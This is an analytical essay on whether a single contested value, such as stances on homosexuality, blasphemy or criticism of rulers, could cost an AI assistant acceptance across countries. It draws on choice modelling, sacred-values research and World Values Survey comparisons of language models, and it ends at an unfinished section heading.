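# Can a Single Contested Value Cost an AI System Its Legitimacy Around the World?

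## What would it mean for one value to act as a veto?

*AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (AP, 2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board that tested Claude, an AI assistant from the American company Anthropic. Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The Board warned that chatbots risk spreading governments' limits on speech. But a Thai official could object just as firmly to a chatbot that made the pamphlet about Thailand's king, because Thai law punishes insults to him.

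Disputes like this one arise from the way companies sell AI assistants. A company trains one model at great expense, then offers it with little or no change in countries whose laws, religions and politics have little in common. Users ask it about homosexuality, blasphemy, their rulers and their armies, and any response, even changing the subject, will offend somebody. The consequences are much harder to predict. Some people who dislike an answer keep using the system for other work, such as spreadsheets. Others might give it up for good, and a government might shut it off for everyone.

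A *contested value* is one on which large groups or governments hold opposing positions, such as the acceptance of homosexuality or the right to mock a religion. A *default* is what a model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. A model has defaults whether or not its developer chose them. For example, a model that nobody instructed about the Thai king still responds in some way when a user mentions him.

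People use *legitimacy* to mean two things. A system has *accepted legitimacy* if people or governments treat it as entitled to the role it plays. It has *deserved legitimacy* if it meets the moral standards that would justify that role, whatever people think of it. The distinction comes from political theory. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006), a study of bodies such as the World Trade Organization, separates the widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule from its actually having that right. The distinction applies only loosely to a chatbot, which does not rule anyone. Its role is to inform and advise many people, and to refuse some of their requests.

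Accounts of legitimacy as acceptance usually start with the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he took legitimacy to consist in people's belief in an authority. He thought that such belief produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit. The political theorist David Beetham objected that legitimacy depends on whether someone could justify the power by standards that the people under it already hold, not on belief alone. His objection matters for AI systems because most users have never seen how their assistant handles most contested values. A devout user may accept an assistant today only because she has not yet asked it about her religion.

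People can also use a system without accepting it. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes legitimacy based on the audience's self-interest, legitimacy based on moral approval, and legitimacy that comes from people taking an organisation for granted. A student might use an assistant every evening for chemistry homework but find its answers on religion offensive. She grants it legitimacy out of self-interest but withholds her moral approval, and download figures would not show her disapproval.

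### Weighing and screening

Economists usually model a buyer as scoring each product on each feature, multiplying each score by the weight she gives that feature, and adding up the results. In this model, a *trade-off* is an objection that enough usefulness, a lower price or easier access can outweigh. A *veto* is a refusal of the whole system because of one feature, and no gain on other features can reverse it. A person with a veto first rules out every option that falls below some minimum on that feature, then weighs only what remains.

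This example compares two invented assistants, scored out of ten. A high price score means the assistant is cheap, and "value fit" means how closely its stance on a contested value matches the user's.

| | Usefulness | Price | Value fit | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Assistant A | 9 | 8 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Assistant B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 |

A user who adds up weighted scores chooses A, even though its stance on the disputed issue is the worst possible fit for her. A user with the same weights who also requires a score of at least 2 on value fit rules out A before adding up the scores. She chooses B, or no system if B doesn't exist.

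Decision researchers call weighing "compensatory" and screening "noncompensatory". *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) illustrates one common form of screening, the conjunctive rule, with a person who considers only homes that are both below a maximum rent and within a certain distance of work. A veto over one value is a conjunctive rule with a single requirement. In *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, Gilbride and Allenby (2004) built a model in which buyers screen first and weigh afterwards, so an option that fails the screen has no chance of being chosen. When they fitted the model to people's choices among cameras, they estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one feature.

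That figure may overstate the support for vetoes, because people also screen to save effort when they have many options. A shopper who skips every camera above a certain price may well look again if nothing cheaper turns up. Screening also doesn't always predict choices better than weighing does. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) compared ordinary weighing with a lexicographic rule, under which a person decides on the most important feature and turns to the next one only to break a tie. Weighing was better overall at predicting answers that the researchers had held back, but the lexicographic rule did better for a considerable minority of participants. A reasonable guess is that most people would also weigh features when judging AI assistants, while some would screen.

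*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) assumes that AI users weigh a plan's features against its price. Zou surveyed 1,999 American users and asked each to choose six times between two hypothetical plans, with "neither" as a third option. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company read the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. She then estimated how much each feature and each dollar of price affected people's choice of plan. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of a dollar gives the monthly discount that would offset the feature. This discount was $11.20 for human review, $6.46 for sponsored answers and $2.97 for training. For highly sensitive tasks, the discount for human review rose to $15.24.

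For someone with a veto, there is no such discount. A respondent who would never accept human review would answer "neither" when offered two plans that both include it. Zou left those answers out of her estimate because she wanted to know how people trade off features when they would choose some plan, so her method could not have detected a veto. She also asked about data handling, not homosexuality or blasphemy. Her dollar figures therefore illustrate a measured trade-off but do not show how common vetoes are.

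A third model falls between these two. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes that people compare only the largest gain and the largest loss from a switch, and accept it if the gain exceeds the loss multiplied by a number M. A larger M means less tolerance for loss. In the example, the largest gain from switching from A to B is 8 points of value fit, and the largest loss is 3 points of usefulness. With M at 1.5, the loss counts as 4.5 and the user moves to B, although the weighted sum favours A. Going back to A would lose her 8 points of value fit, which count as 12, and no gain on a ten-point scale can exceed that. She therefore behaves just like someone with a veto. But if the developer raised A's value fit from 0 to 7, the loss would count as only 1.5, and A's 3-point lead in usefulness would be enough to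 bring her back. With the original scores and M at 3, she would accept neither switch and would stay with whichever assistant she already had.

Dubey and colleagues suggest that M varies with the situation. In their simulation, changing M from 0.8 to 2 between two settings reversed the preferred option in 21.3% of test comparisons. Nobody has yet shown that people choose this way. If they do, the same person could refuse an assistant over its stance in one setting and accept it in another.

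Judgments of deserved legitimacy can also mix weighing and screening. Buchanan and Keohane asked that an institution not persist in serious injustice, that it provide benefits no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and that its conduct match its own stated goals and procedures. They treated these criteria mostly as weights, so an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them and meets them better. But they held that some failures could not be offset. In their example, success at freeing trade could not make up for an institution's human rights abuses.

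### Telling a veto from a strong dislike

An observer can learn very little from a single choice about how a person made it. Suppose a user chooses B. She may have a veto, or she may give value fit a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.2, with the other two weights reduced in proportion, so that B wins by 6.50 to 6.47.

A developer can separate the two cases by improving everything else about A, leaving the disputed stance alone, and seeing whether refusal falls. If A rises to a perfect 10 on usefulness and on price, the user with the weight of 0.25 scores it at 7.5 and comes back, while the user with the veto still refuses. Over a whole population, the developer would cut the price, add abilities, widen access and count the people who still refuse. If their number keeps dropping, the objection was a trade-off for most of them. If it levels off well above zero, the people who remain may be treating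 the value as a veto.

They are only candidates, because the rating scales have a maximum. A user who gives value fit more than a third of the total weight will prefer B even to a perfect A. She can do so without having a veto, simply because she cares a great deal about value fit and has an alternative. If B were unavailable, she would settle for A as long as she thought it better than nothing, while a user with a veto would go without. Refusal is therefore the strongest evidence of a veto when people had no good substitute.

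A *conditional refusal* is one that the user or government lifts once the developer makes a specific concession on the disputed feature. It is easy to confuse with a veto because better performance elsewhere doesn't change either one. Even the user in the example who demands at least 2 on value fit would return to A if its score rose from 0 to 2. Her veto lasts only if the developer cannot or will not raise the score that far, or if she has by then turned against the company itself.

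| | If everything else improves | If the developer gives way on the disputed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |
| Conditional refusal | Refusal stays | Refusal ends |
| Lasting veto | Refusal stays | Refusal stays, because no concession on offer is enough |

All three look alike on the first day, when someone has stopped using the system or a ministry has blocked it. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the two countries became the first to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexually explicit images of women and children without consent. Hardly anyone defends such images, so this was not a contested value in the sense used here, but the case shows how a block begins. The Indonesian ministry called its ban temporary and asked X, the platform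 that carries Grok, for an explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images* (2026). Asking for an explanation suggests a conditional refusal, because the answer could give the government a reason to lift the ban. But officials can call a ban temporary and keep it for years, so only later events can show whether the refusal was conditional.

Asking people directly what they would veto is not very reliable, because in product surveys they often rule out features they only strongly dislike. In *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988) had respondents mark certain product features as completely unacceptable and then judge whole products. Respondents often ignored their own earlier verdicts. In *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992)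 found that, with one common survey method, giving an "unacceptable" feature a very low score predicted choices better than eliminating every product that had it. Sawtooth Software, which makes such surveys, warns its customers that respondents are "too willing" to rule features out.

Researchers who model travel and shopping call that weaker thing a soft cut-off. A hard cut-off removes any option that crosses a person's line, while a soft one marks the option down but lets her choose it if it is still the best on offer. *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021) traces the soft version to earlier work by Joffre Swait. Much of the talk of red lines in consumer surveys probably describes soft cut-offs. It is less clear whether that carries over to religion or sexuality, since people may hold some values sacred, meaning they refuse on principle to trade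 them for money or other ordinary goods.

### How small vetoes add up

A system that takes a stance on many values can lose many users, even if few of them treat any given value as a veto. Suppose 5% of users would reject a system over each of ten values, and these rejections are independent of one another. Then about 60% of users (0.95^10) would accept the system on all ten values, and about 40% would reject it over at least one.

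The share of people who reject the system depends almost entirely on whether the same people object to each disputed default. If the same 5% object to all ten defaults, 95% still accept the system. If a different 5% objects to each, only half do. A survey that reports only the share of objectors to each default cannot distinguish these cases, however large its sample. Researchers would have to compare each respondent's answers across all ten questions.

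Real objections surely cluster to some extent. A person who will not tolerate an assistant that treats homosexuality as acceptable may well feel the same about blasphemy, and the developer loses only one user over both objections. But contested values have, by definition, large groups on both sides, and a default that satisfies a religious conservative may be unacceptable to a secular liberal. A developer who changes a default therefore exchanges one set of objectors for another, and gains only if the new set is smaller or less stubborn. This gives developers a reason to take fewer stances where they can, but not a way to take none, since even a refusal can draw complaints, as it did in the row over the pamphlets.

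### Whose veto, and what it could sink

A government's veto can remove all of an assistant's users in a country, including those who had no objection, while a user's veto removes only that user. Suppose a country has 4% of an assistant's users. If one in twenty of them stop using it because of a default, the company loses 0.2% of its users worldwide. If the government blocks the service and the block works, the company loses the full 4%.

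Governments may also be more inclined than shoppers to decide by screening. In *How Do Leaders Make Decisions?*, the political scientist Alex Mintz (2004) holds that leaders choose in two stages. They first drop any option with an unacceptable result on a critical dimension, usually a political one, and only then compare what is left. Mintz (1995) had argued in *The 'Noncompensatory Principle' of Coalition Formation* that high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a low political score. A later article by Mintz, *Applied Decision Analysis*, points to more than forty articles and chapters that applied the theory, with Jimmy Carter, Mikhail Gorbachev and Saddam Hussein among the leaders studied.

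Those cases concern foreign policy and national security, which differ greatly from licensing a chatbot, and an analyst who already knows which option a leader rejected can easily find a threshold that fits. Still, because the leader's threshold is his own political loss, the theory suggests that government vetoes would be more common where an assistant's answers threaten his position than where they offend many citizens but do him no political harm.

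Whether one value could act as a veto depends on how much acceptance the system would have to lose. Losing some users is an ordinary commercial setback for any product with a distct character. Losing a country is more serious, but the system can still be respected elsewhere. Losing general acceptance would mean that most people or governments, in most places, no longer treat the system as entitled to its role. This could happen even while use kept rising, if people disapproved of the system but had no better alternative. The loss could also spread by example. Like other research on organisations, *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person's own belief that an organisation is proper from the collective judgment they see around them. A well-publicised ban may shift the collective judgment even among people who never minded the default.

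"Global" legitimacy cannot sensibly mean legitimacy in every country. Buchanan and Keohane rejected the proposal that an international institution is legitimate only if all states consent to it, because it would hand "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They were writing about deserved legitimacy. The same standard fails for accepted legitimacy because almost nothing would meet it. Some opponents of a contested value will always refuse the system, but their refusal is a sign of global failure only when people and governments who don't object to that value begin to refuse the system too.

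## Do people hold values they will not trade, and do those values ever give way?

Psychologists have studied the values that people say they will not trade since the 1990s. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, called them *protected values*. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, wrote of *sacred values*, which a moral community treats as so infinitely important that its members consider it wrong even to compare them with money. The two terms overlap almost completely. A sacred value need not be religious, and Tetlock and colleagues' examples include racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to personal freedom.

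Researchers usually identify these values with a single question, which asks whether a person would accept an action "if the benefits are great enough" or reject it "no matter how great the benefits." They treat the second answer as a sign of a protected value, though people who give it might still be willing to trade in practice.

### The marks of a protected value

Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, whatever the results. According to *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000), people who hold forests as a protected value tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, which is called *insensitivity to quantity*. They also say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing, because they care about their own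 part in the destruction.

Both traits would be awkward for the developer of an AI assistant. If a user's objection to mockery of her prophet works this way, limiting the mockery to one conversation in a million would hardly satisfy her. She might also feel that paying for a subscription makes her complicit.

In an unpublished 1996 study, Lim and Baron looked for these marks outside the United States. They gave 58 Malaysian, 90 Singaporean and 66 American students a list of 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. On average, 50% of students who opposed an action but would accept it for a large enough benefit said it would be worse if twice as many people did it, compared with 36% of those who opposed it absolutely. Absolute opponents were also more likely (84% to 51%) to think it wrong to invest in any company or government that took the action.

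The students gave absolute answers about equally often in all three countries, but they protected different things. Only 9% of the Singaporeans were absolutely against banning art that some people find offensive, compared with 37% of the Americans. So a developer can expect to find protected values everywhere, but can't tell from one country which values people in another will protect. More than half of all answers were absolute, but Lim and Baron had chosen the actions partly to provoke such answers, so that share doesn't show how common protected values are in general.

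### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary good such as money. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people are offended when asked what their children are worth in money. A *tragic trade-off* sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another child's.

Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital administrator, to compare their reactions to taboo and tragic trade-offs. In the taboo version, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose which of two dying boys will get it. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he chose quickly or after long thought. Readers then answered questions that the researchers combined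 into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

Outrage averaged 1.51 when Robert saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought, even though Johnny got his liver either way. It was highest, at 5.71, when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. In the tragic version, long thought reduced outrage, which averaged 3.18 when he decided slowly and 4.37 when he decided quickly.

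Readers of the taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral cleansing*, in which people try to reaffirm their values after merely contemplating a forbidden exchange. The researchers concede that the story may instead have convinced readers that hospitals needed more organs.

What counts as taboo depends on the community. In another of their experiments, student activists judged the buying and selling of organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded.

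These results suggest that how a company explains a decision could matter as much as the decision itself. Suppose a developer said it had spent months weighing its revenue from Muslim countries against its policy on cartoons of Muhammad. Like Robert when he decides slowly in the taboo version, it might anger even people who liked the outcome. If it described the same months as a struggle between respect for religion and freedom of expression, the long deliberation should count in its favour.

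### Peace deals with money added

Most of the early experiments gave American students unrealistic stories. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) instead studied people with a stake in a real dispute: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

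All the participants opposed the compromises in the study. Some had strong preferences but might have traded in extreme circumstances. Others, the "moral absolutists", ruled out any exchange, however much their people would gain. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, assigned at random. The first contained only the compromise. The second added a material benefit. The third replaced that benefit with a symbolic concession by the other side over something it held sacred. There were six deals, all based on a two-state solution.

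| Who responded | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
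| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the refugees' right of return as legitimate, but takes none in | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land of Israel |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
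| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate, symbolically |

The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among the students and settlers who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased opposition among absolutists in all three groups. Researchers call this increase the *backfire effect*. Ginges and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that a bigger offer makes the attempt to put a price on the value more obvious.

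Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among the students, as did the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack among the refugees. Intense support for violence fell by about three-quarters among the settlers. Participants did not think these concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so higher expectations of success probably do not explain the change.

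Two interviews in the same article suggest how people who make such a refusal see it. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could make a deal once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Both men were describing conditional refusals, as defined earlier, and both wanted recognition before they would talk.

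The experiments measured anger and support for violence, not whether participants would accept a deal, and an absolutist who is less angry about a deal may still vote against it. The deals were also hypothetical. The concessions were symbolic only in that they brought the participants no material gain. Most required the other side to give up or recognise something that would have been very painful to say aloud.

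### Can a new issue become sacred?

The backfire effect might be limited to attachments as old as those to Jerusalem and the land of Israel, which have carried religious meaning for centuries. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) looked for it in a newer issue, Iran's nuclear programme. They found the effect in an online survey of 75 Iranians, but only eight of them held the programme sacred.

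In a later and much larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal under which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. For some participants, the deal also included $40 billion for Iran. For others, it came with a threat of further UN sanctions if Iran refused. The money and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers pooled them. Fourteen per cent of participants held nuclear energy sacred. Among them, adding either the money or the threat raised the anger they expected from Iranians and lowered approval of the deal. The rise in anger was fairly clear (p = 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 77 tries). The fall in approval was less certain, and was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

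In a parallel experiment on nuclear weapons, 13% of 579 Iranians held the programme sacred, but neither money nor threats backfired. The researchers suggest that Iranians connected nuclear energy with sovereignty and religious duty more than they did nuclear weapons. That may be right, but only 75 people in this experiment held the programme sacred, so it could easily have missed a small backfire effect. A direct comparison of the two experiments also found no reliable difference between them.

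Iranians who held the programme sacred tended to be more religious and closer to the regime, and more of them lived in Iran than abroad. The government had spent years calling the programme an inalienable right. This suggests that a technical policy can become sacred within a few years, though it doesn't prove that official rhetoric was the cause, since the regime's supporters may have differed in other ways. A government could conceivably give the same status to its control over what chatbots say about the nation. A company that then threatened to leave the country might strengthen the objection it wanted to remove.

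In a piece published by the Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran reports that material offers can backfire among Indonesians, Indians and Afghans too. The range of countries is encouraging, but Atran did this research with the same colleagues, Jeremy Ginges and Douglas Medin, and results from unconnected teams would be more persuasive.

### How absolute are the absolutes?

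If a value literally had infinite importance, it would make ordinary life impossible. Anyone who gave human life infinite weight could never drive to the cinema, because driving carries a small risk of killing somebody. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent concept.

Baron and Leshner tested what people do when the violation is small or unlikely. In one experiment, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. Some said they would accept the wheat only if there were no harm, or not even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, these people approved it in 43% of cases. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in 7.5%. In another experiment, people with protected values responded to the amount of harm about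 as strongly as people without them. People seem to be more insensitive to quantity when they describe their values than when they apply them.

Asking people to imagine a benefit great enough to justify the action also weakened some protected values. In one experiment, the share of items that people protected fell from 48% to 34% after this challenge, but stayed the same for unchallenged items. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This overstates their result, since most of the values survived. Baron and Leshner also warn that their results do not predict behaviour.

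Redescribing a trade-off can sway people more than arguing for it. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as a routine or tragic one. Consistent with this, in another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, when two protected values conflicted, people thought in 66% of cases that it would not be immoral to sacrifice one for the other. Leaders at war may respond similarly. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues, partly from the case of the American general George Marshall, that a taboo on a weapon can stop restraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm.

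But Tanner and Medin's *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that describing the same outcome positively or negatively did not change the choices of people with strong protected values. The findings may be compatible, because a tragic description of a loss gives people a second sacred value as a reason to accept it, while a positive description adds no new reason.

### Real money

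Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) used real payments. In the study, 43 adults chose one statement from each of 62 pairs, which ranged from "You are a Coke drinker" and "You are a Pepsi drinker" to belief and disbelief in God. For each choice, they could then name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that contradicted it, or refuse to sell. On average, they named a price for 59% of their choices.

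For every pair, more people were willing to sell their answer than had earlier said they would accept money to change. But the earlier question was about really changing, for instance by disavowing God for life, while the later offer required only a signature, so the increase doesn't prove that people give up values they call absolute when offered money. The refusals aren't conclusive either, because participants received the average over all their items, so refusing to sell one answer cost them less than a dollar on average.

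The stability of the refusals is more telling. When Berns and colleagues repeated the questions 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same answer for 96% of the values they had refused to sell. They also usually explained those choices in terms of right and wrong instead of costs and benefits. Brain scans showed more activity for the unsold values in areas that researchers associate with retrieving rules. A 2026 review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, urges caution about the wider brain research because two of the most direct studies in that field used people chosen for their extreme ideological views.

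Some negotiation experts deny that sacred values exist. Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* quotes Leigh Thompson's view that everyone "has their price" by the definition of a utility function. But a definition can't settle what people do, and an experiment that stops at $100 can't show that nobody would sell for $1 million.

### From holy land to subscriptions

Some everyday purchases do follow sacred rules. Berns and colleagues mention kosher food, and The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* points out that people who don't eat meat never have to weigh the price of a steak. But these rules usually apply to the item rather than the shop, and many vegetarians buy their vegetables from supermarkets that sell meat. An assistant that discusses blasphemy only with people who ask is more like the supermarket, because devout users can avoid the topic. They couldn't avoid the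 assistant's views on religion if it brought them into homework help.

The backfire effect probably applies least to ordinary pricing. Ginges and colleagues explicitly offered money in return for a concession on a sacred value, whereas a company that cuts its price for everyone isn't asking anybody to give up a belief. Most users would see only a cheaper product. A price cut could backfire if users connected it to the dispute, as they might with a free year for users in Pakistan a week after a blasphemy scandal. This complicates the previous section's test for a veto, which was to improve everything else and count who still refuses. Refusals could rise if people see the improvement as a bribe.

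The setting in which people choose may also weaken a veto. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules affected people's approval of harmful decisions when they judged each option alone, but that total harm mattered more when they judged the options together. Somebody who reads about one offensive answer is judging an assistant alone, while somebody choosing between two subscriptions is comparing them. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports that some people sacrifice a value more readily to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain. Dependence could therefore matter too, since a user who has built her work around an assistant would experience giving it up as a loss. Neither study concerned products, so these are guesses, but they agree with the product surveys in which shoppers overrode their own "unacceptable" marks.

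The peace experiments are much more like negotiations with governments than like shopping. A ministry speaks for a group, the dispute is public, and an offer of investment in exchange for tolerating an insult would closely resemble the experiments' offer of a billion dollars a year. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often falsely claim protected values as a bargaining tactic, though Lim and Baron found that posturing could not account for all absolute answers. An official who says that his country will never accept an assistant's treatment of its king may therefore be sincere, or may be trying to secure an investment such as a data centre.

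Offering money would show whether the official is bluffing, since only a bluffer would take it, but it is risky because it would insult a sincere official. A symbolic concession, such as an apology or a public acknowledgement of what the king means to Thais, is safer to try first. It may calm a sincere objector, and the company loses little if the official turns out to be bluffing. The company would still have to consider how users would react, because those who hold free speech sacred could see the apology as trading away their value for market access, which is itself a taboo trade-off.

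## Which values divide countries most, and where do AI systems stand on them?

Countries disagree most about sex, family and religion. In 2013 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 40 countries whether eight behaviours were morally unacceptable. The figures below come from its *Global Views on Morality* (2014). The median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked.

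| Behaviour | Median share calling it unacceptable | A country near the low end | A country near the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 59% | Spain, 6% | Ghana, 98% |
| Abortion | 56% | France, 14% | Philippines, 93% |
| Divorce | 24% | France, 5% | Ghana, 80% |
| Extramarital affairs | 78% | France, 47% | Turkey, 94% |

The gap between countries over homosexuality is about twice the gap over affairs, which most people condemn almost everywhere. Countries can be far apart on an issue without splitting evenly over it. France and Ghana are 75 points apart on divorce, but majorities called it unacceptable in only a handful of the 40 countries. An assistant that treats divorce as acceptable would therefore contradict prevailing opinion in few countries, while either stance on homosexuality would contradict it in many.

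Pew's later surveys found the same divide. In *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020), 94% of people in Sweden said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 72% in the United States, 44% in South Korea and 7% in Nigeria. The gap was just as large on religion. In Pew's *The Global God Divide* (2020), 9% of Swedes and 96% of Indonesians thought that a person must believe in God to be moral.

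These differences have been growing. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys of about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 in *Worldwide divergence of values*. Values about tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. If both trends continue, a developer can't count on these disputes fading, and objections to a default will probably come from whole regions rather than isolated countries.

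### The World Values Survey and its map

Jackson and Medvedev's data came from the World Values Survey, which researchers also usually use to compare AI systems with national publics. Since 1981, its researchers have interviewed people in rounds called waves, which have covered more than 120 countries in total (World Values Survey, 2025). The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Combined with a sister project in Europe, it covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions (European Values Study, *new dataset versions*). An eighth wave began in 2024, but studies of AI systems still mostly use the seventh, so some of their human answers are nine years old.

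In many of the survey's moral questions, respondents rate an action, such as accepting a bribe, having an abortion or cheating on taxes, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised the *Inglehart–Welzel cultural map*, which reduces a country's survey answers to a point on a chart. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how freely people plan their lives without regard to family obligations.

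*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten questions that determine a country's position. According to *Inglehart’s values*, five belong to the vertical axis: the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of whether people want children to learn obedience and faith or independence and determination. The other five concern happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether people put goals such as free speech ahead of economic and physical security. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds which answers tend to go together and gives each respondent a score on each axis. The country's point is the average of its respondents' scores.

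The map's two dimensions account for only a little over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty basic values, according to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011). The map also isn't based on any questions about blasphemy, criticism of rulers or military use of AI. A model could therefore match Thailand's position on the map exactly and still outrage Thais with a joke about the king.

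The survey's organisers describe the movement of countries towards the map's secular, self-expressive corner as "emancipatory moral progression". Many people in the opposite corner would call it moral decline. A model's position in the secular, self-expressive corner is not evidence that its values are better.

### Where the models fall

Early studies such as *Which Humans?* (2023) and CIVICS (2024), a collection of statements on disputed issues in several languages, examined models that companies have since replaced. In June 2026 *The Economist* gave 25 newer models the World Values Survey. *AI Worldviews* (2026), a summary of the results by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, reports that most of the models fell in the self-expression half of the map. The magazine's chart shows them clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from most national populations. Grok was an exception, with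 more traditional answers.

A developer's home country did not reliably predict its model's position. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 had nearly identical positions, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional-to-secular scale. Tunguz attributes the similarities to shared training data and the differences to later training, in which developers shape how a model responds. This explanation is plausible, but the models' positions on a map can't confirm it.

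Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found a similar pattern among twelve models, most of them small and no longer new. They compared the models with 88 countries. All ten models that they could place landed in the self-expression half. These are five of them:

| Model | Developer's base | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular |
|---|---|---|---|
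| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |

Higher numbers mean more self-expressive or more secular. Qwen2.5-7B is 0.8 units from GPT-4o but 4.8 units from Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model in the same family. A government that chose a Chinese model to avoid Western views on sexuality might still get them, though these ten questions don't measure how the model would treat criticism of the government.

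Two models had no position because they refused to answer too many questions. Llama3.1-8B, from the American company Meta, would not rate homosexuality or abortion under any wording. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, would not answer the question about national pride. The second refusal is reasonable because a chatbot has no nationality, and it shows that some of the questions don't suit a machine.

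### How steady are these positions?

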